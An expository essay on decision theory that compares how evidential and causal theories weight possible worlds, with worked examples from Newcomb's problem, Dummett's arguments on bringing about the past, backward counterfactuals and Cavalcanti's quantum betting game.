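# How to weight possible worlds when a choice bears on the past

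## How decision theories weight possible worlds

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. Most versions use expected value. For each option, the agent lists the ways things might turn out, multiplies the value of each by a weight that stands for its likelihood, and adds up the products. She should take the option with the highest total. Theorists disagree about the weights. The rival weights usually coincide in everyday choices, but they differ when a choice bears on something earlier than itself: when it is a sign of what somebody predicted last night, when it causes a past event (if that is possible), or when the past and the laws of nature together determine it.

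Ahmed's *Evidential Decision Theory* gives a simple example. A man must bet $1 on one of two horses, Red Cadeaux or Dunaden. Winning on Red Cadeaux is worth 8 to him, winning on Dunaden is worth 10, and losing on either is worth 0. He is 75% confident that Red Cadeaux will win and 25% confident that Dunaden will. Betting on Red Cadeaux scores 8 × 0.75 = 6 and betting on Dunaden scores 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so he should bet on Red Cadeaux.

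In both sums a win for Red Cadeaux has the weight 75%, since the bet has no bearing on the race. But weights cannot always be the same for every option. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who must decide whether to study for an exam. She values passing after study at 1, passing without study at 5, failing after study at −8 and failing without study at −2. If she gives passing the same weight whether or not she studies, not studying scores higher whatever that weight is, because it is better by 4 if she passes and by 6 if she fails. That is the wrong result if studying helps. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying then scores 0.1 and not studying −0.6. So some weights have to change with the option, and decision theorists disagree about which ones.

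### Options, worlds, credence and value

A possible world is a complete way things might be, including the past, present and future. A proposition is the set of worlds where it is true. The agent's options are also propositions. In his *Philosophical Papers*, the philosopher David Lewis takes them to be the most detailed descriptions of her present action that she can make true at will. Exactly one option is true at each world. If A is an option, an A-world is any world where she takes it.

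Two functions describe the agent's state of mind. Her credence C(w) is her degree of belief that w is the actual world, and V(w) is the value she puts on w. Her credences over all worlds sum to 1, and her credence in a proposition is the sum of her credences in the worlds where it is true. The notation and the simplifying assumption that there are finitely many worlds come from Rabinowicz (2009), *Letters from Long Ago*.

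She also has conditional credences C(w|A), her credence in w supposing that she takes A. This equals C(w) divided by C(A) if w is an A-world, and zero otherwise.

### The evidential and the causal formula

Evidential decision theory (EDT), whose classic source is Richard Jeffrey's 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, scores an option by

V(A) = Σ_w C(w|A) · V(w)

where Σ_w means "sum over all worlds w". To compute it, throw out every world in which the agent does something else, scale up the credences of the remaining worlds until they sum to 1, and use those as the weights. V(A) measures how good the news would be that she is going to take A. Ahmed, who defends the theory, puts it in one line: "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

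Causal decision theory (CDT) weights worlds by how likely the option is to bring them about. Lewis gave his version in *Causal decision theory* (1981). It starts from dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a full statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. One K might be that the lamp lights if she presses the switch and stays dark if she doesn't; another, that the bulb is dead and the lamp stays dark either way. Exactly one K holds at each world, and she has no influence over which. Lewis's score is

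U(A) = Σ_K C(K) · V(AK)

Here AK is the proposition that she takes A and that K holds, and V(AK) comes from the evidential formula with AK in place of A.

The evidential score can be written in the same form. As Gallow points out in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, it follows from the definition of V that V(A) = Σ_K C(K|A) · V(AK) for any division of the worlds into K's. The two theories therefore differ only in how they weight each dependency hypothesis. An evidential theorist uses C(K|A), her credence in the hypothesis given the option, while a causal theorist uses C(K), which is the same for every option. If taking A is evidence that the agent is in a favourable K but does nothing to bring that K about, the evidence raises V(A) but not U(A).

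Both formulas divide by credences, which must therefore be above zero. V(A) is defined only if C(A) > 0, and U(A) only if C(AK) > 0 for every K in which the agent has any credence. Lewis therefore had to assume that the agent is never absolutely certain that any such AK is false. His reason, which Rabinowicz quotes, is that such certainty would amount to a firm resolve never to change one's mind, which is objectionable. The assumption is harmless for most choices, but some of the stranger ones violate it.

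### Imaging

Lewis's formula is one member of a larger family. Write K_v for the dependency hypothesis that holds at world v. Since C(K) is the sum of the credences of the worlds in K, the causal score expands to

U(A) = Σ_v C(v) Σ_w C(w|AK_v) · V(w)

Now replace the term C(w|AK_v) with a placeholder:

U(A) = Σ_v C(v) Σ_w I(v,A)(w) · V(w)

The placeholder I is an imaging function. It takes a world v and an option A and returns a probability distribution over worlds, with all of the probability on A-worlds. The probability this distribution gives to a world w, written I(v,A)(w), is how likely it is, starting from v, that w would be the outcome if the agent took A. The inner sum is the value of taking A as things stand in v, and the outer sum averages that value over the worlds the agent thinks she might be in. Imaging moves the credence in each world v to A-worlds in the proportions given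 by I(v,A), so the total weight of an outcome world w is Σ_v C(v) · I(v,A)(w).

Causal theorists fill in I differently. Howard Sobel used objective chances: I(v,A)(w) is the chance, in v, that w would be the case if the agent took A. Robert Stalnaker, and later Allan Gibbard and William Harper, used the agent's credence in plain counterfactuals of the form "if I took A, outcome O would result". This is simpler, but it requires a fact about what would result, and Gallow gives an example in which there is none. Someone offers to sell you a bet for $100, and the bet pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false and get zero credence, so this terrible bet scores zero, no worse than refusing it. The versions that use chances avoid this problem. Gallow shows that Lewis's and Sobel's formulas agree as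 long as it is determinate what chances each option would produce and the agent has no evidence about the future that bypasses those chances.

EDT can be written in the same form, though its defenders do not usually present it that way. If I(v,A)(w) is C(w|A) for every v, then I meets the definition of an imaging function and the schema reduces to V(A). Under EDT, each world's credence therefore passes to the A-worlds in proportion to how credible they already are, however little they resemble the original world. A causal theorist instead wants each world's credence to go to A-worlds that match it in everything the option does not affect.

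### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which the theories disagree, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents a version in which an agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box, or both. A predictor has already forecast her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he forecast that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She knows all this and knows that he is reliable.

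Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and the chooser cares only about money. Four kinds of world matter. Let p be her credence, before choosing, that the opaque box is full.

| World | Value | Weight under EDT | Weight under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | $1,000,000 | 0.99 | p |
| One box, empty | $0 | 0.01 | 1 − p |
| Two boxes, full | $1,001,000 | 0.01 | p |
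| Two boxes, empty | $1,000 | 0.99 | 1 − p |

For EDT the sums are:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Taking one box has a much higher evidential score here, and it would still have the higher score if the predictor were far less accurate. It only has to raise the agent's credence in the million by more than 0.001, which it does if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

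For CDT there are two dependency hypotheses: the box is full whatever she does, and the box is empty whatever she does. She assigns them probabilities p and 1 − p.

U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(two boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two boxes win by $1,000 at every value of p. If she starts out evenly split, for instance, the scores are 500,000 and 501,000.

The gap comes from how the imaging functions move credence between worlds. Consider a world in which she takes one box and it is full. When she evaluates taking both, CDT moves all of that world's credence to the world in which she takes both and the million is still there. EDT moves 99% of it to a world with a different past, in which the predictor made the opposite forecast yesterday and left the box empty.

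### One box or two

The case for taking both boxes begins with dominance. The million is either in the opaque box or it isn't, the agent gets that box on both options, and taking the other one as well adds $1,000 either way. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds an imaginary friend who helped fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for the agent. The friend will signal to take both whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent can act on that advice without seeing the signal. Causal theorists also object that EDT has agents "managing the news", a phrase Gallow reports in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*. They mean that EDT's agents pick the act that indicates a good world over the act that would improve the world they are in.

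One-boxers reply with a taunt, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Arif Ahmed and Huw Price turned it into an argument, which *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) sets out in steps. The argument is that one-boxing returns more on average than two-boxing, that everyone can see this beforehand, and that CDT therefore commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option. With the 99% predictor, a large group of one-boxers would average $990,000 each and a large group of two-boxers $11,000. Money is the only goal in the problem, and the agent can choose which group to join.

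Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was already absent when they chose. The predictor "pre-rewards" irrational people, and it is no credit to them that they end up rich. But Lewis did not think this reply should move a one-boxer, and he called the dispute a standoff. Suppose the predictor announces that he will instead leave a million for whoever he predicts will choose irrationally by the evidential standard. The announcement gives the choice he means to reward the highest evidential score, so that choice is rational by the evidential standard and the story contradicts itself. An evidential agent can never expect in advance that irrationality, as she understands it, will get the million. She can therefore consistently reject the principle that two-boxers rely on, that a good enough predictor can always make the rational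 poor.

Weatherson gives a different argument against the taunt, using a game in which EDT does worse on average. The player sees how a fair coin lands, but a demon does not. The player then declares Up or Down. The demon, who has predicted the player's strategy with near-perfect accuracy, uses the declaration to guess how the coin landed.

- After heads and Up, the player gets 40 if the demon guesses heads and 400 if he guesses tails.
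- After tails and Up, the player gets 40 if he guesses heads and 28 if he guesses tails.
- After tails and Down, the player gets 0 if he guesses heads and 44 if he guesses tails.
- After heads and Down, the player gets nothing.

Everyone should declare Up on heads. On tails, an evidential player declares Down, because she gets 44 if she declares Down and the demon foresaw it, but averages 34 if she declares Up and he foresaw that. Her declaration therefore always reveals how the coin landed, and she averages 42. A player who follows Gallow's version of CDT declares Up on both heads and tails, so the demon has to guess without that information, and she averages 127.

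Weatherson does not conclude that EDT is false. If the 400 payoff in the game were less than 60, the evidential player would again have the higher average return, although that payoff has no bearing on what either player should do after tails, the only point at which they differ. Average returns show which theory it would have been good to follow from the start, and that can depend on parts of the game that can no longer be reached by the time of the choice. That seems right, and it means an evidential theorist needs more than average returns to support EDT. A causal theorist can grant part of the one-boxer's point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which it is rational to cultivate in advance a disposition to take one box, although taking one box is still irrational.

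### Three ways a choice can bear on the past

In Newcomb's problem the choice is evidence about the past because the choice and the forecast have a common cause, the agent's state of mind yesterday. Jeffrey, in the chapter *Decision*, describes such problems as ones where you see your acts as mere symptoms of conditions you would promote or prevent if you could. The textbook case is based on tobacco companies' past suggestion that smoking does not cause cancer and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose someone who believes this values smoking without cancer at 1, neither smoking nor cancer at 0, smoking with cancer at −9 and cancer without smoking at −10. Her credence in cancer is 80% if she smokes and 20% if she doesn't. Under EDT, smoking scores −7 and abstaining scores −2. Under CDT, smoking is better by 1, whatever her credence that she has the gene.

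This first relation does not depend on time order. Lewis pointed out that the problem would be the same if the forecast came during or after the choice, provided that the choice had no effect on the forecast. He argued that two prisoners who think alike, each deciding whether to betray the other, also face a Newcomb problem, because each one's decision is evidence of the other's but does not cause it.

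A choice might also cause an earlier event. If taking one box put the money there yesterday, the true dependency hypothesis would be that the contents depend on the choice, and CDT would value taking one box at 1,000,000 and taking both at 1,000. The causal formula holds fixed whatever the agent cannot influence, which in ordinary life includes the whole past, but it has no separate rule that the past must stay fixed.

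Determinism gives a third relation between a choice and the past. Let H be a complete description of the world at some time long ago and L a statement of the laws of nature. If determinism is true, H and L together imply what the agent does. In Lewis's example, a man puts his hand down, and H and L imply that he does; had he raised it, either H or L would have been false. This relation is stricter than correlation, since there is no possible world in which H and L are true and he raises his hand, and it is also different from the choice causing anything in the past. It creates a problem for imaging, which has to move each world's credence to worlds in which the agent takes the option being evaluated. If the history and laws of a world v rule that option out, every world that could receive v's credence differs from v in its history or its laws, so the theory can't hold both fixed.

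Decision theories disagree about which weights may vary with the agent's choice and which must stay the same whatever the agent does. The student in the opening example had to let her weight for passing vary with her choice, and nobody objects to that. Evidential theorists let the weight of any fact vary, however old the fact is, as long as the option is evidence for it. Causal theorists let weights vary only where the option makes a difference to how things turn out. For most choices, this is equivalent to holding the past and the laws of nature fixed, but the two rules differ when an option can cause an earlier event or when the past and the laws allow only one option.

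## Choices that cause earlier events

In backward causation, an effect happens before its cause. If a choice can have such an effect, the agent can influence part of the past, and a causal theorist has no reason to hold that part fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) notes that philosophers paid the idea little attention before the 1950s. Hume had defined a cause as the earlier of two events, which ruled out backward causation, and nothing anyone had observed seemed to require it. Since then, some physicists and philosophers have used it to interpret results in quantum mechanics.

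### Affecting the past without changing it

An act that caused an earlier event would help to make the past what it was, without changing it. Nobody can change what has already happened, which is the usual objection to backward causation, but nobody can change the future in that sense either. Someone who shuts a window before a storm keeps the floor dry without turning a future in which it gets wet into one in which it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction, and adds that backward causation requires future events to be as real as present ones, because something that does not exist cannot cause anything.

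In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), the philosopher Michael Dummett describes a father who hears on the radio that his son's ship sank two hours ago and that there were a few survivors. He prays that his son was among them. He is asking God to have saved his son at the time, not to undo a drowning, and this makes sense if God already knew two hours ago that he would pray. An opponent will say that the prayer is pointless because it cannot work if the son drowned and is superfluous if he survived.

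Dummett replies that the same reasoning would show that nobody should take shelter in an air raid. If a bomb is going to kill you, precautions are useless, and if it isn't, you don't need them. This argument was popular in London during the bombing, but hardly anyone now accepts it. It has the same form as the dominance argument for taking both boxes. If going to the shelter means losing some sleep, staying in bed is better whether you are going to die or to live. As in the exam example, the mistake is to give each outcome the same weight whichever option you choose. Dummett asks what refutes the fatalist without also refuting the case against affecting the past. Saying that one argument concerns the future and the other the past doesn't answer him, because the question is why that difference should matter.

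### The chief's dance and the bilking objection

Max Black put a stronger objection in 1956, which philosophers call the bilking argument. Suppose someone claims that a later event A causes an earlier event B. If we wait until B has happened and then prevent A, B has happened without A, so A did not cause it. If nobody could prevent A once B had happened, A would depend on B, but a cause of B should be independent of it. In Black's story, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, Houdini calls a coin toss in advance and is nearly always right, which might suggest that the toss causes the call. But once he has called, a bystander can stop the toss or set the coin down the other way up.

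In Dummett's main example, the young men of a tribe go on a lion hunt to prove their courage. They travel for two days, hunt for two and travel home for two, and observers then tell the chief whether they were brave. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, including the last two, when the hunt is already over. Telling him that the men have already either been brave or not is no use, because that is the fatalist's argument. A better challenge is to ask him to dance after the observers have reported that the men were cowards. If he dances and the report was true, dancing does not guarantee earlier bravery. If he tries to dance and something always stops him, dancing is not fully in his power. He might also dance and then find that the observers had lied, and if this kept happening, he would have to stop trusting such reports.

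Dummett concludes that the chief cannot hold three beliefs together: that his dancing goes with the men's earlier bravery, that he can dance whenever he likes, and that he can find out whether they were brave regardless of whether he intends to dance. He can keep his practice if he gives up the last belief. That would be a strange attitude for most people, who assume they can learn about the past whatever they plan to do, but it is consistent. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, argues that even this concession is unnecessary, since bringing about the past is conceptually no more problematic than bringing about the future and makes sense without any restriction on what the agent knows.

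One further reply to Black is that bilking refutes only the cases in which somebody intervenes. If a bystander stops the toss, that toss caused nothing, but undisturbed tosses may still cause Houdini's calls, just as a forward cause can work on most days and fail when someone interferes. The problem with this reply is that every successful intervention leaves an effect that needs some other cause. Another reply is that, if the backward cause is real, attempts to prevent it after its effect has occurred will always fail. A third is that the intervention might itself have an earlier effect. Perhaps Houdini stays silent whenever someone is going to stop the coin.

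The restriction on knowledge is enough for Newcomb's problem, because the box is opaque and the agent cannot wait to see the million before taking both boxes. Cavalcanti (2009) argues in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* that every Newcomb problem needs some such concealment. An agent who could learn the forecast could always do the opposite, and no predictor could then be reliable. Bilking therefore threatens any reliable correlation between a choice and an earlier event that the chooser can observe before choosing, whether or not the choice causes the event.

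### A choice that fills the box

Newcomb's problem includes a backward cause if the predictor has foreknowledge of the agent's choice, rather than predicting it from her state of mind. Her choice today causes him to have known yesterday what she would choose, and he filled the opaque box if he knew she would take only that box. Dummett mentions acts with this structure, in which someone does something so that another person will have known about it beforehand and acted on that knowledge. There is no causal loop because the box's contents do not influence her choice.

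One way to apply causal decision theory is to treat past histories as the states and give each the same weight for every option. The predictor put in the million in one relevant history, with credence p, and left the box empty in the other, with credence 1 − p. The expected payoffs are then the same as in the original problem, and the payoff for taking both boxes is $1,000 higher for every p. The agent would take both even if she were certain that doing so had emptied the box. She makes the fatalist's mistake about the past by holding the contents fixed although they depend on what she does.

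Using Lewis's dependency hypotheses avoids the mistake, because their definition does not require the dependence to run forwards in time. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who is certain that her choice determines the contents of the opaque box takes only that box.

She may well be unsure whether her choice causes the box to be filled. Let r be her credence that it does, and q her credence that the box is full whatever she does. The remaining 1 − r − q is her credence that the box is empty whatever she does.

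| Dependency hypothesis | Credence | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full only if she takes one box | r | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Full whatever she does | q | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty whatever she does | 1 − r − q | $0 | $1,000 |

Multiplying each value by its credence and adding gives

U(one box) = 1,000,000r + 1,000,000q

U(both boxes) = 1,000r + 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − r − q) = 1,000 + 1,000,000q

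Both totals include 1,000,000q, so the comparison doesn't depend on how likely she thinks it is that the box is full anyway. One-boxing has the higher score exactly when 1,000,000r > 1,000, which means r must exceed 0.1%.

The threshold for r, the agent's credence in the backward cause, rises a little if that cause is unreliable. Suppose it would give a 99% chance that the million was there if she takes one box and a 1% chance if she takes both. One-boxing then requires 0.98r > 0.001, so r must be above roughly 0.102%. She might also have some credence s in the opposite hypothesis, that taking one box causes the box to have been empty and taking both causes it to have been full. If both causes are perfectly reliable, one-boxing requires r − s > 0.001, which means her credence in the backward cause must exceed her credence in its opposite by more than 0.1 percentage points.

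Using past histories as states gives the same result, as long as their weights can vary with the option. Gallow explains that Lewis called a division into states rich if, given an option and a state, the dependency hypothesis makes no further difference to value. "Full" and "empty" form a rich division for someone who cares only about the money. Cavalcanti gives the causal weight of a state S as Σ_K C(K) · C(S|AK). For "full", this is r + q if she takes one box and q if she takes both. The fault in the past-history version was that it held these weights constant.

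### What the causal theorist concedes to EDT

When r is above 0.1%, both theories say that the agent should take one box, but for different reasons and often by very different margins. Suppose that r is 1%, that the agent splits the rest of her credence evenly between a full and an empty box, and that the choice matches the contents 99% of the time. The causal scores are 505,000 for one box and 496,000 for both. The evidential scores are still 990,000 and 11,000. If the transparent box held $100,000 instead of $1,000, the causal scores would be 505,000 for one box and 595,000 for both, so the causal agent would take both, while the evidential agent would still take one.

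A causal theorist can thus recommend one box here without accepting that a choice is worth making because it is good evidence about the past. It still matters to him whether the choice caused the box to be filled or the agent's state of mind yesterday caused both the choice and the filling. A long record of successful predictions is no help in telling these explanations apart if both make that record equally likely.

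Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, argue that the causal theorist has to concede more than this. They take an example from Dummett (1954). Over several months, someone finds that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which makes it a Newcomb problem because staying silent saves tuppence whether or not the envelope contains a bill.

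In 1954 Dummett held that a cause cannot come after its effect, and he called apparent exceptions "quasi-causal". By 1964 he was calling the same kind of relation backward causation. Whether CDT recommends paying the tuppence or staying silent depends on whether the word "cause" covers this relation, although the envelopes and the regularity are the same either way. Price and Liu ask how a causal theorist could decide which usage is right. If she relies on a criterion unrelated to rational choice, such as time order, she has to explain why rational choice should always follow it. But if she counts something as a cause whenever it would be rational to use it as a means, she has to know whether saying "Click!" is rational before she can apply CDT, so CDT no longer guides her.

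The argument works well against anyone who would take both boxes only because they were filled before the choice. It is less effective against Lewis's version, which does not rely on time order. Price and Liu expect that, whatever criterion a causal theorist proposes, they could describe a reliable correlation that fails it and still seems worth exploiting. But Dummett defended saying "Click!" only on the condition that the regularity had no other causal explanation. In the standard Newcomb problem, the agent's state of mind when the predictor studied her provides such an explanation. A causal theorist can therefore agree with Dummett about the envelopes, on the ground that a backward cause is the best explanation left, and still take both of Newcomb's boxes. However, she still needs an account of causal dependence that neither assumes that causes come first nor presupposes what it is rational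 to do.

### Counterfactuals that hold the past fixed

Many causal theorists would give that account in terms of counterfactuals. An opponent of Dummett can say that if he had kept quiet, there would still have been no bill and he would be tuppence richer. But whether that is true depends on how we decide what would have happened. Rennick and McDonnell (2025), in *Backwards counterfactuals*, discuss a time traveller, Niamh, who bangs her knee as she climbs into her machine in 2020 and steps out in 1970 to find a bruise. She says that if she hadn't banged her knee, she wouldn't have the bruise. A common rule of thumb is to suppose the change that a counterfactual describes while keeping everything before it as it actually was. The 1970 bruise comes before the 2020 bang, so the rule keeps the bruise and makes Niamh's remark false. Rennick and McDonnell object that the rule makes all such statements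 false "by fiat", however strong the causal connection is.

The rule has the same effect on the weights in a decision. Suppose that in one world the agent took one box, and her choice caused the million to be placed in it. If the imaging function must preserve everything before the choice, then when she considers taking both boxes, it moves this world's credence to a world where she takes both and the million is still there. Her credence r in the backward cause then makes no difference, even if it is 100%, and the counterfactual theory again reduces to the past-history theory.

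Lewis's own rules for comparing worlds do not mention the past. In order of importance, they are to avoid large, widespread violations of law, to maximise the region in which particular facts match those of the actual world perfectly, and to avoid even small violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. In ordinary cases these rules favour worlds that match the actual past, because a small violation just before the time of the antecedent is enough to make the antecedent true. An exact match afterwards would usually take a huge violation, to wipe out every trace of the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads the traditional theory as requiring a match up to the time of the antecedent, and concludes that the theory cannot represent backward causation. Rennick and McDonnell think that Lewis's framework can handle such cases with some amendment.

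The simplest alternative is to hold the future fixed instead of the past, but this lets the past vary too much. It allows worlds in which Niamh doesn't bang her knee because she has no knees. Another proposal is to fix the history before the earlier event, together with the traveller's own experiences up to the time of the antecedent. This fails if Niamh stays in the past, narrowly escapes death in 1980, and attends her own birth in 2000. If she had died in 1980, she would not have attended her birth as an adult. But the birth is among her own earlier experiences, so the rule holds it fixed, including her presence there as an adult.

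Alison Fernandes proposed in 2021 to hold fixed everything for which the deliberating agent has reliable evidence that is independent of her decision. This would suit a decision theorist, since it leaves open what is in an opaque box but fixes, for example, the fact that there are two boxes in the room. Rennick and McDonnell object that some time travellers lack the relevant evidence, that particles cannot deliberate, and that the truth of a counterfactual would depend on who was deliberating. The last objection is more serious for a theory of causation than for a theory of choice, which already allows credences to differ between agents.

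Their own proposal, the "modal moat", fixes everything before the earlier of the two events, leaves open what happens from then on, and requires the world just before the later event to be approximately as it was. The match has to be approximate because a perfect one would need a large violation of law to bring history back on course, and the smallest such violation would be a bruise that appeared in 1970 without a bang. The closest world would then still contain the bruise, and Niamh's remark would again be false.

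The moat gives the same verdicts as Lewis's dependency hypotheses in both versions of Newcomb's problem. In the original, it fixes the state of mind that the predictor studied, because that came before the filling. If she takes both boxes, he therefore still makes the same forecast and the million stays where it is. In the version with a backward cause, the filling is open, and taking both boxes would have left the box empty. But this does not give a causal theorist an independent answer to Price and Liu. Rennick and McDonnell chose their rule partly by judgements about what causes what, so it cannot settle a case like "Click!", where those judgements are in dispute.

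### Cavalcanti's quantum betting game

Cavalcanti argues that the same uncertainty about causes already arises in physics laboratories, and that it should lead causal agents to bet against quantum mechanics. He begins with a game show. Alice, in Amsterdam, has a long row of sealed boxes, each with a red and a green button. Pressing a button releases a marble of that colour, marked +1 or −1, and destroys the other marble in the box. Charlie, in Brisbane, has a matching row and presses his buttons at random. For each pair of boxes the host, Bob, multiplies the two numbers. He then averages the products for each combination of colours and computes

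F = M(red, red) + M(red, green) + M(green, red) − M(green, green)

where M(red, green), for instance, is the average product for the pairs in which Alice pressed red and Charlie pressed green. Alice wins $1,000,000 if F is greater than 2.8 and nothing otherwise. She can also decline to play and take a sure $1,000.

Suppose every marble already has its number before anyone presses a button. For a single pair of boxes, let x and x′ be the numbers on Alice's red and green marbles, and y and y′ those on Charlie's. F equals x(y + y′) + x′(y − y′). Charlie's two numbers are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, which makes F either 2 or −2. The average over many pairs therefore cannot be above 2, unless the numbers are correlated with the buttons. Yet almost everyone who plays gets about 2.828 and wins. Bob explains this by saying that the boxes predict which buttons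 people will press and contain marbles numbered accordingly.

An evidential agent plays. If a causal agent believes Bob, she reasons that her choice of buttons does not influence the numbers, so she should not count on the correlation. She expects F to be at most 2 and takes the $1,000. Cavalcanti compares this to a Newcomb problem with a million closed boxes, in which the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the one he expects the agent to pick. She is confident that whichever box she picks will contain the money. But the causal probability that any given box contains it is one in a million, so picking one is worth $1 to her.

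Physicists can build the marble game with pairs of entangled particles, which are particles prepared together so that their measured properties are correlated. The buttons become choices of what to measure. John Bell's theorem limits F to 2 if the results have only local causes and those causes are independent of the choice of measurements. Quantum mechanics allows values up to 2√2, about 2.828, and experiments routinely exceed 2. Cavalcanti considers four accounts of why:

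- **Acausal correlations:** nothing causes the match between the distant results.
- **Nonlocal causation:** one measurement influences the other at a distance.
- **Superdeterminism:** earlier causes fix both the results and the experimenters' choices, much as in Bob's story.
- **Retrocausality:** the choice of measurement influences the particles' earlier state.

Superdeterminism has the same structure as the original Newcomb problem, while retrocausality matches the version in which the choice fills the box. Nonlocal causation and retrocausality let a causal agent use the quantum probabilities. Superdeterminism limits her expected F to 2, and Cavalcanti believes that the acausal account does too. If her combined credence in these two accounts is ε, her expected F is at most 2ε + 2√2(1 − ε). This is less than 2√2 whenever ε is above zero, so Bob can set a winning threshold between her expectation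 and the value that experiments produce. An ε of about 3.4% is enough to bring her expectation down to his threshold of 2.8. More experience would not help her, since all four accounts fit the same results.

This argument has a gap because Alice's prize depends on whether the actual F is above the threshold, not on her expected F. The same causal account is correct for every pair of particles, so over a long game she should have credence 1 − ε that playing leads to an F of about 2.828 and credence ε that it leads to 2 or less, rather than expecting a value in between. Lewis's formula then values playing at about 1,000,000 × (1 − ε), so she should accept the bet unless ε is above 99.9%. As before, she needs only 0.1% credence in accounts on which her choice makes the winning result available.

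Bob can repair the argument by raising the sure payment. If ε is 1%, the causal agent values playing at about $990,000, so she will accept a sure $995,000 instead, even though she is almost certain that players win $1,000,000. For any ε above zero, some payment produces this result, but when ε is small she gives up very little.

She can also deny that ε is above zero. Cavalcanti admits that superdeterminism has very low credibility, since it needs conspiratorial correlations between the particles and whatever determines the experimenters' choices. A referee suggested that agents may ignore such remote possibilities, as people ignore the chance that drinking a cup of tea will destroy the universe. Cavalcanti replies that the tea hypothesis has an equally credible opposite, on which not drinking the tea destroys the universe, so the two cancel. Superdeterminism has more in its favour, because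 it keeps causation local, as relativity seems to require.

His treatment of the acausal account is easier to resist. It assumes that each dependency hypothesis makes the two distant results statistically independent given the measurements. Someone who thinks the correlations have no cause can reject that assumption and treat the chance of each pair of results as a basic fact that depends on both measurements. The chance of each product then depends on which button she chooses, even though the chance of each result for Charlie's marble alone does not, and she can use the quantum probabilities. In that case only superdeterminism contributes to ε.

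A causal theorist who accepts every premise can still decline the bet and say, as Lewis said of Newcomb's millionaires, that the game rewards irrationality. Cavalcanti points out the odd consequence that causal agents with different credences in the four accounts would demand different terms before playing, so their bets would reveal their opinions on a question that no experiment can settle.

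## Whether a past event can still have a chance

A causal theorist who uses dependency hypotheses can include backward causation in those hypotheses. Sobel's version of causal decision theory weights outcomes by objective chances, and on the usual view of chance, a past event has a chance of either 1 or 0. Eagle (2012), in *Is the Past a Matter of Chance?*, quotes Lewis's example of someone making her way through a labyrinth. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon rises and falls with each turn, but once she gets there before noon, her chance of having done so is 100% for ever. If chance works like this, the chances at the time of a choice give each past event the same weight under every option, even if one option would cause that event.

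### What present chances do to a backward cause

Take Dummett's chief on the last day of his dance, when the hunt is over but the observers have not yet reported. Suppose that dancing costs him 10, that a brave hunt is worth 100 to him and a cowardly one 0, and that dancing now raises the probability that the men were brave from 0.2 to 0.8. Let p be his credence that they were brave. In worlds where they were, the present chance of their bravery is 1 whether or not he dances, and in the other worlds it is 0 whether or not he dances. With these chances as weights, Sobel's formula gives

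U(dance) = 100p − 10

U(no dance) = 100p

Dancing loses by 10 at every value of p. If the chance of bravery instead depends on its causes, including the dance, the formula gives

U(dance) = 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70

U(no dance) = 0.2 × 100 = 20

The first calculation repeats the fatalist's mistake, and the chief's opinion about the dance makes no difference to it. Suppose he has credence r that dancing has this effect and credence 1 − r that it has none. Weights based on causes favour dancing when 60r > 10, which means when r is above one sixth, but weights based on present chances are against dancing even if r is 1.

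Someone who thinks that chance depends on time could reply that the formula should use chances from just before the hunt. Lewis's account of chancy causes, in a postscript to *Causation*, gives this some support. He counts one event as a cause of another if the second would have been much less probable without the first, and he notes that an event may have different chances at different times. For a backward cause, the relevant chance has to be the effect's chance before it occurs.

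But if the formula uses those early chances for everything, it ignores whatever has happened since. Suppose the chief bet on a coin toss on the fifth day and saw the coin land in his favour. Before the hunt he had a 50% chance of winning that bet, so the formula would value his winnings at half their actual amount. He needs weights that treat the result of the toss as settled and the men's bravery as open, even though the toss came after the hunt, because his dancing can affect their bravery but not the toss.

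### Chances relative to causal histories

Cusbert (2018), in *Backwards Causation and the Chancy Past*, defends a view of chance that draws this distinction. He rejects what he calls the temporal view, on which chances are relative to times and all chancy events lie in the future. On his causal view, chances are relative to causal histories and all chancy events lie causally downstream. In his dissertation, *The arrow of chance*, he says that it is the causal history, and not the past, that cannot be chancy. An event already in the causal history therefore has a chance of 1, whatever its date.

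When all causes come before their effects, the causal view gives the same results as the temporal one. Nothing that happens today can affect yesterday's coin toss, so nobody can change its chance by betting on it now. The two views differ when a later event causes an earlier one. The men's bravery causally depends on the chief's later dance, so relative to the dance's causal history, it can have a chance of 0.8 if he dances and 0.2 if he doesn't.

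This does not make chance follow mere correlation, which is what an evidential theorist would want, so the causal view still favours taking both boxes in the original Newcomb problem.

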